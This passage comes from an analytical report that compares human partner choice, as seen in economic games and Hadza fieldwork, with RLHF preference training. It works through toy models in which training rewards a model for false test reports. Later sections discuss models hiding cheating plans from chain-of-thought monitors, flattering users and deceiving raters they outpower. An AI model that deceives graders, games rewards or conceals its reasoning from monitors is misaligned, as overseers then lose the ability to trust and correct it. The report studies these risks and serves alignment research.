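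### Cooperation and honesty in adults

Economic games let researchers compare people's conduct across tasks with real money. Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand (2014) collected decisions from more than 1,400 people and found what they called a "cooperative phenotype". People who gave up more for others in one cooperation game also did so in different ones, and their behaviour was fairly stable over an average of 124 days. But people who cooperated more were not significantly more willing to punish those who broke norms. Rand told the Yale Daily News that the study did not address how much of the trait was due to genes or environment, but a theory of social selection depends on the trait being at least partly heritable.

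Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017) again found positive correlations across games, among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. But games resemble one another, so the correlations may not extend to behaviour outside them. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) found that people's decisions in such games poorly predicted how they behaved when someone asked them for help or a donation.

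Two experiments have compared people's honesty in quite different situations. Potters and Stoop (2016) had students play a game in which they could safely overstate their winnings, then deliberately overpaid some of them by bank transfer and asked by email whether the amount was right. Students who had claimed more in the game were less likely to report the overpayment. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2018) found that passengers who dodged fares on French public transport also cheated more in laboratory tasks. Both results support the view that honesty is somewhat consistent across situations. The true correlation may be stronger than the measured one, because a player who claims high winnings may just have been lucky.

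### When nobody is watching

Close supervision can make nearly everyone look honest. May tested 245 pupils at a Manhattan school, and Time reported that 3% cheated when teachers watched them closely, but many more did when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention. Someone who had seen only the supervised exam could hardly have told which children would cheat when unwatched.

Adults are often more honest in private than a purely selfish person would be. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) had people roll a die unseen and paid them according to the number they reported. A five paid the most and a six paid nothing. About 35% reported a five, roughly twice the share expected by chance. The researchers estimated from the number of sixes that 39% of people were honest and that about 20% lied as much as they could. Fours were also reported more often than chance would produce, which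 suggests that some people wanted extra money without looking, or feeling, like complete liars. This fits Miller's mixed traits rather well.

Some apparent generosity depends on what the other person will know. In studies by Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), participants had $10 to divide with a stranger, or could take $9 and leave without the stranger ever hearing of the game. Someone who cared only about money would stay and keep the $10, and someone who cared about the stranger would stay and share it. In the first study, 11 of 40 people left. When the stranger would not learn where any money came from, only 1 of 24 left. Those who left seem to have given up $1 to avoid disappointing the stranger.

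People help others modestly more when someone can observe them. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018) combined 117 papers and found a correlation of about 0.14 between being observable and helping. The effect was larger when real observers were present than when people merely felt watched.

People choosing partners can allow for an average fall in generosity when no one is watching, but they will misjudge some partners if some people's generosity falls much further than others'. There is some evidence that people differ in this way. In Dai and colleagues' study, fare dodgers who cared about their image cheated less when the experimenters could check, so a test under observation would have missed some of the people it was meant to find.

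### Reputation and partner choice among the Hadza

Smith (2019), in *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation*, looked at whether virtue helps people gain partners or have more children among the Hadza, a small foraging society in northern Tanzania. About 1,000 people identify as Hadza, and 200 to 300 of them still get most of their food by hunting and gathering. They live in camps of about 30, share food widely and can move to another camp whenever they like, so they seem to need good partners and to be free to choose them.

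The first part of Smith's University of Pennsylvania dissertation uses a game with honey. On visits in 2010, 2013, 2014 and 2016, researchers gave each player four straws of honey. Each player decided in private how many to keep and how many to put into a box for the camp. The researchers added three straws for each one in the box and divided the total equally among the players. In all, 383 people in 56 camps took part, 137 of them in more than one year.

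Generous players lived with other generous players in every year, as partner choice would predict, but they didn't seem to have sought each other out. People who had given similar amounts in one year were no more likely to share a camp later. The generosity of a player's current campmates predicted how much the player gave, but the player's own past giving did not. For each extra straw that campmates gave on average, a player gave about half a straw more. Since only 22% of a person's campmates were still with them at the next visit, Smith concludes that the Hadza adapt to local norms instead of having fixed cooperative or selfish dispositions.

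However, each year's game was a single test, and averages over ten games might have shown more stability. The estimated effect of an earlier contribution was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.18. If contributions varied about as much in each year, this rules out strong stability but only just rules out the correlation of 0.2 that the Columbia inquiry found between single tests.

For the second part, 94 people in 12 camps ranked photographs of their campmates by who shared the most food, worked hardest, told the fewest lies and had the best heart. They also ranked the men as hunters. Two people refused to rank anyone for honesty, saying everyone in their camp was a liar. The Hadza broadly agreed that generosity and hard work make a good heart, but they agreed little about which campmates had one. In a camp with eight judges, Smith estimates the correlation between two people's rankings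 at 0.04 for both a good heart and honesty, 0.03 for generosity and 0.23 for hunting.

The Spearman-Brown formula, which applies to judges as well as tests, gives eight pooled opinions a reliability of about 0.70 for hunting but only 0.25 for a good heart, so even a camp with plenty of gossip would have an unreliable idea of who was good. Smith takes this as a sign that the Hadza may lack stable moral dispositions. Coren Apicella, who supervised the dissertation, offered another explanation in Sexton's *Hunter-gathers agree on the importance of morality and generosity*: people and groups change so often that moral reputations are hard to track. A man may also be reliably generous to some campmates and mean to others, in which case they would disagree about him even though each accurately described how he treated them.

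Smith then asked people whom they would like to live with if they moved camp the next day. They somewhat preferred people they had ranked as generous, honest and hard-working. In the largest camp, going from last to first for generosity moved a person up about 1.2 places out of eleven as a preferred campmate, and for honesty about 1.6. Among men alone, going from last to first as a hunter moved a man up about 2.4 places, more than any of the moral traits did, although the estimates overlap considerably.

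Smith also compared people's popularity as campmates with their number of living children, controlling for age, sex and marriage, and found no association. Because preferences for good character were weak and being preferred had no visible reproductive benefit, Smith concludes that partner choice does not maintain cooperation among the Hadza and probably did not drive the evolution of cooperation in humans.

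### Later results and the replies open to partner-choice theorists

The preferences were less fixed than the dissertation suggests. Smith and Apicella (2020), in *Partner choice in human evolution*, combined the 2016 rankings with new ones from 2019, covering 156 people in 17 camps. By 2019 the Hadza preferred generous campmates more strongly than good foragers. Those with more schooling, paid work or village life seemed to value generosity most, though Smith and Apicella call this evidence anecdotal. In *Hadza hunter–gatherers with greater exposure to other cultures share more* (2022), people with more outside contact also shared more with campmates they had ranked as generous.

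If a few years of contact with schools and villages can change what people want in a partner, the strong preference for virtue in Western experiments may be largely cultural. The trust that many Americans place in someone who refuses to sacrifice one person for five may also be largely cultural, since Hadza participants had no such preference in Smith and Apicella's *Hadza hunter-gatherers are not deontologists and do not prefer deontologists*. But the Hadza's earlier indifference to virtue in a partner could equally be a product of local conditions, in which case it is weak evidence about ancestral humans.

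Partner-choice theorists can also argue that camp membership is a poor measure of partner choice, because people may join a camp for its water or their relatives and then choose partners within it for hunting, childcare or help in illness. Frequent moves may also matter. In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, Daniel Smith, Mark Dyble and colleagues (2016) found more reciprocal sharing among the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, in camps whose membership changed less. If ancestral groups were more stable than Hadza camps, people would have had longer to learn whom to trust.

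Another reply is that strong sharing norms may leave little difference in generosity for people to choose between. If everyone has to share, a good hunter is worth more than a willing sharer, because the meat will be divided anyway. Kristopher Smith accepts this as a possible explanation. The norms may still hide differences in private generosity that would matter to a partner. Hadza hunters sometimes bring meat into camp after dark to avoid sharing it, and have asked to hide carcasses under a researcher's vehicle. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* reports that in another experimental game, Hadza participants rarely shared equally when they could keep more, and many took everything. The trouble with this reply is that it makes partner choice compatible with almost any result, because the theory could then account for both visible differences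 in generosity and their absence.

Better support comes from several places Smith reviews, where good reputations do seem to bring benefits. Martu foragers in Australia prefer to hunt with people who share more, regardless of how well those people hunt. In villages in Dominica and the Peruvian Andes, people with a reputation for cooperating have more social ties. Among the Agta and the BaYaka of central Africa, people with more ties receive more food and help and have more surviving children.

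Together these studies link generosity to reputation, reputation to partners and partners to children, but no single population in Smith's review shows all three links. The links could also arise even if nobody chose partners for their character, because a healthy person with a large family has more to give, more relatives to call on and perhaps more children. Reputations in the Dominican village also changed more slowly than behaviour did, so some people may have still been benefiting from a reputation for generosity after they had stopped being generous.

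### What present-day correlations can show about past selection

Even a perfect study of living people would measure selection now. Breeders estimate the effect of selection in one generation with a simple equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$ is the difference in a trait between the average parent and the average person, with each parent weighted by number of offspring. $h^2$ is the heritability, the share of the variation in the trait that offspring can inherit. $R$ is the resulting change in the trait in the next generation.

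In a made-up but plausible example, people who are one standard deviation more generous than average have 1% more surviving children, and the heritability of generosity is 0.3. Generosity then rises by 0.003 standard deviations a generation. Over about 330 generations, or some 9,000 years, this adds up to a full standard deviation, which makes the average person more generous than 84% of the original population.

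No study of the Hadza could detect such an effect. They have about three living children each on average, but the number varies so widely that detecting a 1% difference would take a sample of roughly 50,000 people, and Smith had 93. His estimate is compatible with anything from about 5% fewer to 4% more children for each place a person rises in the ranking. It counts against a large present-day benefit from being a popular campmate, but not against a smaller one that could still have reshaped human character over a few hundred generations.

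A trait can also stop predicting reproduction because selection has made it nearly universal. Natural selection built the heart, but nearly everyone has a working one, so hearts explain little of the variation in family size. If partner choice long ago gave almost everyone enough guilt to be a tolerable partner, the remaining differences in guilt might not affect how many children people have. Those differences could also persist because cheats do well while they are rare, as in some of the mathematical models.

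Even a strong correlation between popularity and number of children today would not establish that partner choice shaped human morality. Popular people among the Agta may have more children because of modern trade, inherited land or a large family, and popularity may depend on qualities unrelated to virtue. To connect such a result with evolution, researchers would need to show that the same benefit recurs in societies with very different ways of life, and that the trait people choose is partly heritable. They would also need a measure of character that covers many occasions, including some when nobody else was there.

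## From partner choice to preference training: where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Partner choice and preference training both start with someone comparing candidates. The woman who wants to open a shop compares the card player with other people she might work with, and the rater compares an answer that cites an invented court case with one that doesn't. Each can respond only to what she notices, and each judges the candidates against their rivals. A fairly honest man may lose the shop to a more honest one, and a fairly good answer may lose to a better one. In most other ways the two processes differ:

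| | Partner choice among people | Training on preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | People who will have to live with the partner they pick | Raters, and then a reward model that predicts their choices; neither has to rely on the winner |
| What they observe | Conduct in several settings over months or years, along with gossip and facial expressions | Usually one prompt and two responses |
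| Whether they remember | They remember past conduct and tell others about it | The reward model scores each response without any record of what the chatbot did elsewhere |
| What carries over | Genes, if people with good partners have more children | Weights, which the training algorithm adjusts directly |
| Whether the chosen party can conceal or leave | People can hide misconduct, move away or refuse a partner | The model can't leave, but its responses can contain faults that raters don't notice |
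| What happens to unobserved conduct | The cheat keeps what he gained unless someone finds out | Nothing scores it, so it changes only as a side effect of training on other conduct |

The woman loses money if she trusts the wrong man, so she has a reason to get better at judging people, but a rater who prefers a convincing falsehood loses nothing by it. Developers can check the raters' work and replace careless raters, but they catch this mistake only if they notice the falsehood themselves.

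People can gain from cheating in secret, as a card player does when he keeps his winnings. A language model in training has no comparable incentive, because only scores change its weights. A false answer that nobody scores brings it no advantage, so training puts no direct pressure on it to behave worse in private. But training can reward deceiving raters when they see an answer and can't check it. If a false answer pleases them more than the true one, training makes the false answer more likely.

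### What the training objective leaves out

The last stage of RLHF has a mathematical objective, and one can work out exactly how a model that met it perfectly would behave. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a response. The starting model gives the response with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, the trained model gives it with probability $\pi(y|x)$, and the reward model's score for it is $r(x,y)$. Training looks for the model that makes this quantity as large as possible:

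$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the training prompts. The first sum is the expected score. The second is the penalty for differing from the starting model, which is zero if the two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

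Now take a single prompt and define a new set of probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(x,y)$ and putting the result into the brackets above turns their contents into

$$\beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The sum measures how far the trained model is from $\pi^*$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$.

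The best way to answer a legal question therefore depends only on the scores and starting probabilities for that question. The objective is an average of terms, one for each prompt, and no term compares the model's conduct across prompts. A model that could adjust its answers to each prompt independently could be honest in one context and dishonest in another without being penalized for the inconsistency.

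Suppose two prompts are equally common in training. One asks a legal question, and the other asks the model whether the code it has just written passed its tests. For each there are only two responses, one truthful and one false, which the starting model gives equally often, and $\beta$ is 1. Raters look up the court case, so the truthful legal answer scores 2 and the false one 0. They can't rerun the tests and they like good news, so the false report scores 2 and the truthful one 0. A lead of 2 points multiplies the odds of a response by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which gives the following comparison:

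| Model | Truthful about law | Truthful about code | Average score | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 88% | 12% | 1.76 | 0.33 | 1.43 |
| Starting model | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mostly truthful in both | 88% | 88% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The mostly truthful model comes last because the raters prefer the false report, not because it is consistent. If they preferred the truth in both places, it would come first, but its consistency would still earn it no extra points.

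Sharing a model's reputation among the people who score it would change the result. Suppose the people who score legal answers always hear about false test reports and take 3 points off the legal answer of any model that gave one. A false report still gains 2 points on the code prompt but now loses 3 on the legal one, so a truthful report is 1 point ahead. The best proportion of truthful reports rises from 12% to 73%, although the people scoring the reports are as easy to fool as before. RLHF doesn't share reputation this way, because the score for the legal answer depends only on the legal prompt and response.

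The objective can, however, link different virtues within one response. Suppose honesty and kindness are worth 1 point each, a response with neither scores 0, and the starting model produces all four combinations equally often. If a response with both virtues scores 2, then 73% of the honest responses will be kind, and so will 73% of the dishonest ones. If raters treat the virtues as complementary, so that a response with both scores 3, then 88% of the honest responses will be kind, but still only 73% of the dishonest ones. The two virtues are then correlated within a response, but we still can't infer anything about honesty in a test report from a kind answer about medicine.

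### Five routes by which unity could still enter

Nobody trains a fully flexible model, and raters presumably have some general standards. A model could acquire consistency across situations, or unity of character, in at least five ways. The list is this report's own analysis.

1. Raters may apply one standard everywhere. If the truthful response leads by 2 points at every prompt, the best possible model is truthful at every prompt, although nothing in the objective connects them. Consistency of this kind fails wherever the raters can't tell what is true.

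2. Raters may see several acts in one long conversation. If they score the conversation as a whole, a false statement in the tenth reply can spoil the credit for the first nine. The model then has something like a pooled reputation, which lasts until the conversation ends.

3. The starting model may already be consistent. Suppose it writes half its responses in the voice of a character who is honest and kind, and half in the voice of one who is neither. If raters give 2 points for honesty and ignore kindness, honest responses rise to 88%, and kind ones rise with them. A consistent starting model also resists bad scores to some extent. If it is truthful about test results 99% of the time, the raters in the earlier example reduce this only to 93%. But when $\beta$ is 0.25 instead of 1, the same scores bring it down to about 3%.

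4. The model uses the same parameters in every context. An adjustment that makes truthful legal answers more likely also alters the test reports, for better or worse. If the network already contains something that affects truthfulness in general, strengthening it may raise the scores sooner than learning separate rules for law, medicine and code. This resembles Sperber and Baumard's argument that sincere fairness saves people effort. With enough training, though, a network may still learn the exceptions that raters reward.

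5. Users and developers select among whole models. Someone who catches a coding assistant giving a false test report may stop asking it about law as well, and a developer may hold back a model that does badly in one area, however well it does in the others. This is the closest parallel to partner choice, because the whole model is accepted or refused. It is also a coarse filter, since developers release few models and each decision covers a great many traits at once.

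Raters who judge alike, a consistent starting model and shared parameters could each make a model consistent, even if no chooser drew conclusions about its character. A model's consistency therefore would not show that anything like partner choice had produced it. The same problem arose with animals, where a single hormone can make behavior consistent.

### Natural selection, breeding and training

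Alignment writers have often compared training with evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI may end up wanting something other than what its developers trained it for, just as people use contraception even though natural selection favoured those who left more descendants.

Critics reply that training is more like selective breeding. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and in what surroundings, much as developers decide which prompts a model is trained on and what earns a high score. Over thousands of years, people turned wolves into dogs, which mostly get on well with humans. Training is more precise than breeding because an algorithm can calculate how to adjust each weight to raise the score, while a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear. A language model has already learned concepts such as honesty from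 text, so training may be able to tie its behaviour to those concepts.

Some writers argue that training can instil traits that evolution could not. Natural selection won't produce an animal that cares only about the welfare of unrelated animals, because it would leave fewer descendants than its rivals. But a developer can reward a model for acting only for the welfare of others, and the model has no descendants to favour. If these writers are right, we should not expect trained models to follow the social rules of evolved creatures.

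This seems right about what developers can aim for, and it fits the point that a model doesn't gain from secret cheating as the card player does. But developers select responses and can only hope for the motives behind them, and breeding gives no particular reason to expect good conduct outside the conditions the breeder tested. A dog from a line of gentle family pets may still bite the postman. People also enjoy flattery, so a developer who selects for conversations that users enjoy may get a model that flatters them. And evolved self-interest can get into a model through the text it first learned to imitate, because that text came from people.

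### Judges with a bias

Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, uses evolutionary game theory to study how RLHF depends on the judge. The game has two populations of model instances, each of which is either aligned, meaning it responds in keeping with the prompt and human values, or misaligned. The judge compares one instance from each population and divides a reward of 1 between them. An aligned instance gets $1-\varepsilon$ against a misaligned one, which gets $\varepsilon$ because the judge sometimes makes mistakes. Two aligned instances get $a$ and $b$, and two misaligned ones get $c$ and $d$. In each population, a strategy that earns more than the average becomes more common.

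If the judge has no strong preference for either population, an aligned instance does better than a misaligned one against any opponent, and both populations become aligned. Suppose instead that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the judge gives the first population only 0.05 when both instances are aligned. Against an aligned opponent, an instance from the first population does better by being misaligned, because it then gets 0.1 from the judge's mistakes. If the judge still divides the reward evenly between two misaligned instances, the favoured population becomes aligned and the other misaligned. Mattsson reports this outcome for a biased judge.

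However, Mattsson's stated condition is that the judge also disfavours the same population when both instances are misaligned. On the stated payoffs, if the disfavoured instance gets 0.05 in that case as well, it does best by doing the opposite of its opponent, while the favoured instance does best by doing the same as its opponent. The two populations therefore cycle and never settle. Averaged over the cycle, about 94% of the disfavoured population is misaligned, so the warning about bias still holds.

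The bias needn't be deliberate. It could come from a liking for certain features of presentation, and Mattsson gives an example in which this is hard to avoid. When raters choose between two correct answers to a maths problem, their choice reinforces something other than correctness, such as brevity or an authoritative voice. The game is less useful for studying consistency, because each instance has one strategy for everything. It can't represent an instance that is honest about law and dishonest about code.

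### Wanting approval and deserving it

RLHF turns human raters' approval into a score, and people also care a great deal about approval. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make a hypothetical "brain-like" AI safe, thinks approval works quite differently in the two cases. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he proposes that the human brain has an innate "approval reward". You feel good when a friend who is paying attention to you seems pleased, and bad when she seems displeased. The reward then spreads to occasions when she isn't there and you only imagine what she would think. He thinks this is why people take pride in following norms even when nobody is watching. The brain circuit behind this reward is his hypothesis and has not been established.

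Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. He expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following the rules, and to be ruthless and deceptive underneath. The difference is that a person's brain can reward or punish a mere thought, such as the thought of lying to a friend, while the owner rewards only what she sees. A reward model that scores finished responses seems closer to the owner's button than to the brain.

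Byrnes says language models pick up some of the behaviour that approval reward produces in people, because they learn from human writing. He therefore doesn't conclude that they must turn out like the robot, but he takes no position on whether this behaviour will last as they become more capable. On this account, a language model's good character would come mainly from the people it imitates, and human feedback might bring that character out but wouldn't be its source.

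In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers giving brain-like AI an approval reward. If the AI wants the approval of a man called Hugh, it is likely to learn to come across in a way he likes, because Hugh expresses approval on every occasion when he approves, while only some of those occasions involve honesty. Byrnes also thinks that coming across as honest is easier to learn than honesty, because how someone comes across affects the other person's immediate reaction. He has more hope for virtues that grow out of something the AI already wants. For example, a dislike of being confused might develop into pride in explaining things truthfully to others.

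The point about Hugh carries over to preference data fairly well. Raters chose every winning response in a set of comparisons, whether it was honest, clear, flattering or merely long. But a language model doesn't have to discover honesty from the comparisons alone, because it has already read about many honest people.

Byrnes also worries about differences in power, which he discusses through a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A vastly more capable AI could find lies for which getting caught was practically inconceivable, and then nothing would stop it from lying. On this view, the desire for approval can produce cooperation among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another, but it can't make a superintelligent AI kind to humans.

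The optimist replies that Byrnes is honest mainly because he cares about being an honest person, not because he fears exposure. He worries about lying even to people who wouldn't mind, yet he is hardly bothered by annoying people when he publicly disagrees with them and is confident that he is right. People can also be moved by how they would appear to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom is likely to expose them. The pessimist says that pride in one's character still needs occasional contact with other people's real reactions, and that people with unchecked power often start to behave badly. Byrnes comes to think that virtue can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only with the right kind of motivation, which nobody will get automatically.

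Theories of partner choice give some support to both the pessimist and the optimist. By the earlier inequality, cheating is advantageous when $g > pL$. This supports the pessimist, because great power lowers both the chance of exposure, $p$, and the loss that follows, $L$. A powerful cheat can hide things better, and other people can't easily do without him. The optimist can answer that people who evolved under a high $pL$ may want to be fair for its own sake, and would still want to be fair after $pL$ fell. This answer doesn't automatically apply to a language model, whose motives have a different history.

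### Partners whose calculations nobody sees

In the envelope game, Ada trusts Ben because she can see that he hasn't looked at what he would gain by letting her down. Many current language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In principle, a grader could read this reasoning to see whether the model had considered what it could get away with.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) recommends hiding the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, this is meant to keep models from evading the systems that monitor their reasoning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a model may learn to write misleading reasoning if its score depends on that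 reasoning.

Where developers follow this advice, graders see a model's answer but not whether it calculated first, as if they could see whether Ben cooperated but not whether he looked. Training can then reward a good answer, but it can't add a reward for reaching that answer without calculation. In the game, if Ben could look unnoticed, he would do better by looking.

Showing graders the reasoning wouldn't necessarily help. Some people in Engeler and Raihani's experiment hid their calculating when others would otherwise have known about it. Similarly, a model whose score depended on its reasoning might leave the calculation out of the text while still doing it inside the network. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders saw the reasoning by mistake in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that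 Anthropic had made the same mistake.

Monitors can still read text that the graders don't read. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than one that omits it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. This resembles the variant of the envelope game in which a partner gains trust by not checking who is watching.

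If a monitor finds a plan to cheat, the developer can pause the training or refuse to release the model. The developer can thus reject a partner that has been seen calculating, which a grader of single responses cannot do. But a developer who instead retrained the model until the monitor found nothing might favour models that keep the plan out of their written reasoning.

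## What human raters' judgments contain

Thorndike's officers gave high marks on every trait to the men they thought well of. A rater who judges a chatbot this way will overestimate the truthfulness of a friendly, fluent response, so a model can get some credit for honesty by being charming, which weakens the pressure to be honest. A rater who treats virtues as complementary will instead notice the false claim and give the friendliness less credit because of it. Scores for honesty and friendliness would rise and fall together with either rater, so we can't tell from the correlation alone which kind of rater produced it.

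### Separate scores for separate qualities

Most preference data contain only the winner of each comparison, but a few datasets also contain scores for particular qualities. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe how about 1,000 people in the United States scored chatbot responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response. In an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), a single rater had scored each response for the same five qualities. The other four qualities had these correlations with helpfulness:

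| Quality | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

These correlations vary more than Thorndike's, which were suspiciously even. But length and complexity are neither good nor bad in themselves, so a rater who likes an answer has no reason to rate it as longer or more complex. Humour and creativity are a better test for a halo effect, because people generally like both. In Open Assistant, another set of human ratings, neither had a correlation above 0.35 with overall quality. A halo effect across all the ratings would probably have made these correlations higher.

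The correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness is harder to interpret. Much of it must be real, because a wrong answer is usually unhelpful, and Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy matters more once nearly all responses are coherent. But some of it seems to come from the raters. Two raters' scores for helpfulness agreed at about 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and so did their scores for correctness. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such raters has a reliability of about 0.92. If raters' errors about helpfulness were unrelated to their errors about correctness, the two averages could hardly correlate above 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were identical. (For single ratings the limit would be 0.79.) The calculation is rough and 0.94 is only slightly above the limit, but the difference suggests that the same errors affect both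 scores.

A halo effect would produce this result, but so would an ordinary oversight. A rater who misses a false claim will overrate the answer's correctness and, reasonably given what she believes, its helpfulness.

None of the HelpSteer qualities is exactly a moral virtue, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) includes some that come closer. Its participants sent an opening message, rated replies from up to four models on a scale of 1 to 100, and continued the conversation. They then scored their favourite reply for seven qualities, including factuality, safety, helpfulness and how well it reflected their values. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, averaged the scores for each quality for each of 21 models. The seven averages had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.92 across the models, so models rated more helpful were usually also rated more factual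 and safer.

This may be a halo effect, but the models, which date from 2023, also differed a lot in ability, and a weak model can easily be incoherent, wrong and unhelpful at once. Chen and colleagues have some evidence that people did tell the qualities apart. Participants who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants had scored highly on it, and the effect disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the wrong quality. One person's halo can't explain this, because the scores and the ratings came from different people.

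### When the rater is a language model

UltraFeedback is another well-known dataset with several scores per response, but GPT-4 supplied the ratings, so correlations between those scores would be evidence about how GPT-4 judges rather than how people do.

AI raters may also have halo effects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) used 30,000 tests to check 20 language models for 30 human biases, including the halo effect. Each bias appeared in at least some of the models. The tests involved managers' decisions, such as how to divide a budget, so they don't show how strongly a halo affects a model scoring another model's responses.

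People who build AI judges already take precautions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) normally has the judge consider one criterion at a time, and cites Thorndike's paper as one reason. But a judge that considers only whether a response is kind can't give kindness more credit when the response is also honest. Any complementarity must then come from the rule that combines the separate verdicts.

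### What wins a comparison

A single overall rating reflects much besides virtue. Chen and colleagues compared PRISM replies to the same message, allowing for which model wrote them. Replies one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, and a similar increase in lists and headings went with 1.9 more points. Refusals and disclaimers lowered the rating by 2.1 points, relevance raised it by 3.7, and cautious phrases made almost no difference. Participants also thought longer replies were more factual, though nobody independently checked whether they were.

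Which responses raters prefer also depends on where the comparisons come from. Movva and colleagues, in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, while the raters in PRISM and in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, disliked them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) likewise reports that arena voters, unlike raters in other datasets, don't seem to prefer polite responses, and that their votes do little to encourage harmless ones.

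So raters who each apply one standard may still disagree with raters elsewhere. A model trained on a mixture of these datasets might joke in one setting and be solemn in another, which may be appropriate. It might equally be careful about harm only when requests resemble those the careful raters judged.

### One overall judgment or two

An overall judgment also requires raters to decide how much each quality matters. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. Dai and colleagues asked raters to compare responses separately for helpfulness and safety, and also collected overall comparisons of responses from the same stage of the project. Raters agreed with one another 69.00% of the time about helpfulness and 66.53% about safety, but only 61.65% overall. Researchers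 who checked a sample approved at least 90% of the separate comparisons and fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Raters' agreement on overall judgments is about 12 percentage points above that, and their agreement on helpfulness is 19 points above it. Raters can agree about every quality and still disagree overall. Suppose two raters both think a refusal is 2 points safer and 2 points less helpful than a detailed answer. If one counts safety double and the other counts helpfulness double, they will choose different answers.

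A single global score therefore doesn't measure a response's character more clearly than separate scores do. It partly reflects how each rater personally weighs one virtue against another. However, many of the prompts in this project were meant to provoke harmful answers, and raters probably face fewer conflicts between virtues with ordinary requests.

Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They then trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. This lets developers set the trade-off between helpfulness and harm. But because the limit applies to the average, harmless responses to some prompts can still offset a harmful response to another.

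### Raters who contradict themselves

People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in which one person had rated identical or very similar material more than once. One PRISM participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. When two PluriHarms prompts meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 about one time in six.

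Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such lapses are systematic, whereas random lapses would mostly cancel out over many raters. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

This link may be partly arithmetic, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself and will look consistent even if she isn't careful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. The PluriHarms ratings concern prompts, so they don't directly measure how people judge a chatbot's conduct. Still, in nearly a fifth of cases the verdict depended on which raters the researchers kept.

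How much this weakens the pressure on a model depends on the kind of inconsistency. In the earlier training example, truthful answers led by 2 points, and the best possible model was truthful 88% of the time. If three raters in ten choose at random, that falls to 77%, so training still favours truthful answers, but less strongly. If raters instead apply a strict standard to one wording and a lax one to another, the model can learn that pattern, and training rewards it for responding to the wording.

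### Sycophancy: a different answer for each user

Raters with steady standards can still reward inconsistency if one of those standards is agreement with the rater. Suppose Anna believes that a tax cut will raise revenue and Bill believes that it won't. Each tells a chatbot their view, asks what it thinks, and gives 1 point more to the answer that agrees. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the best possible model tells Anna 73% of the time that the tax cut will raise revenue, and tells Bill the same thing 27% of the time.

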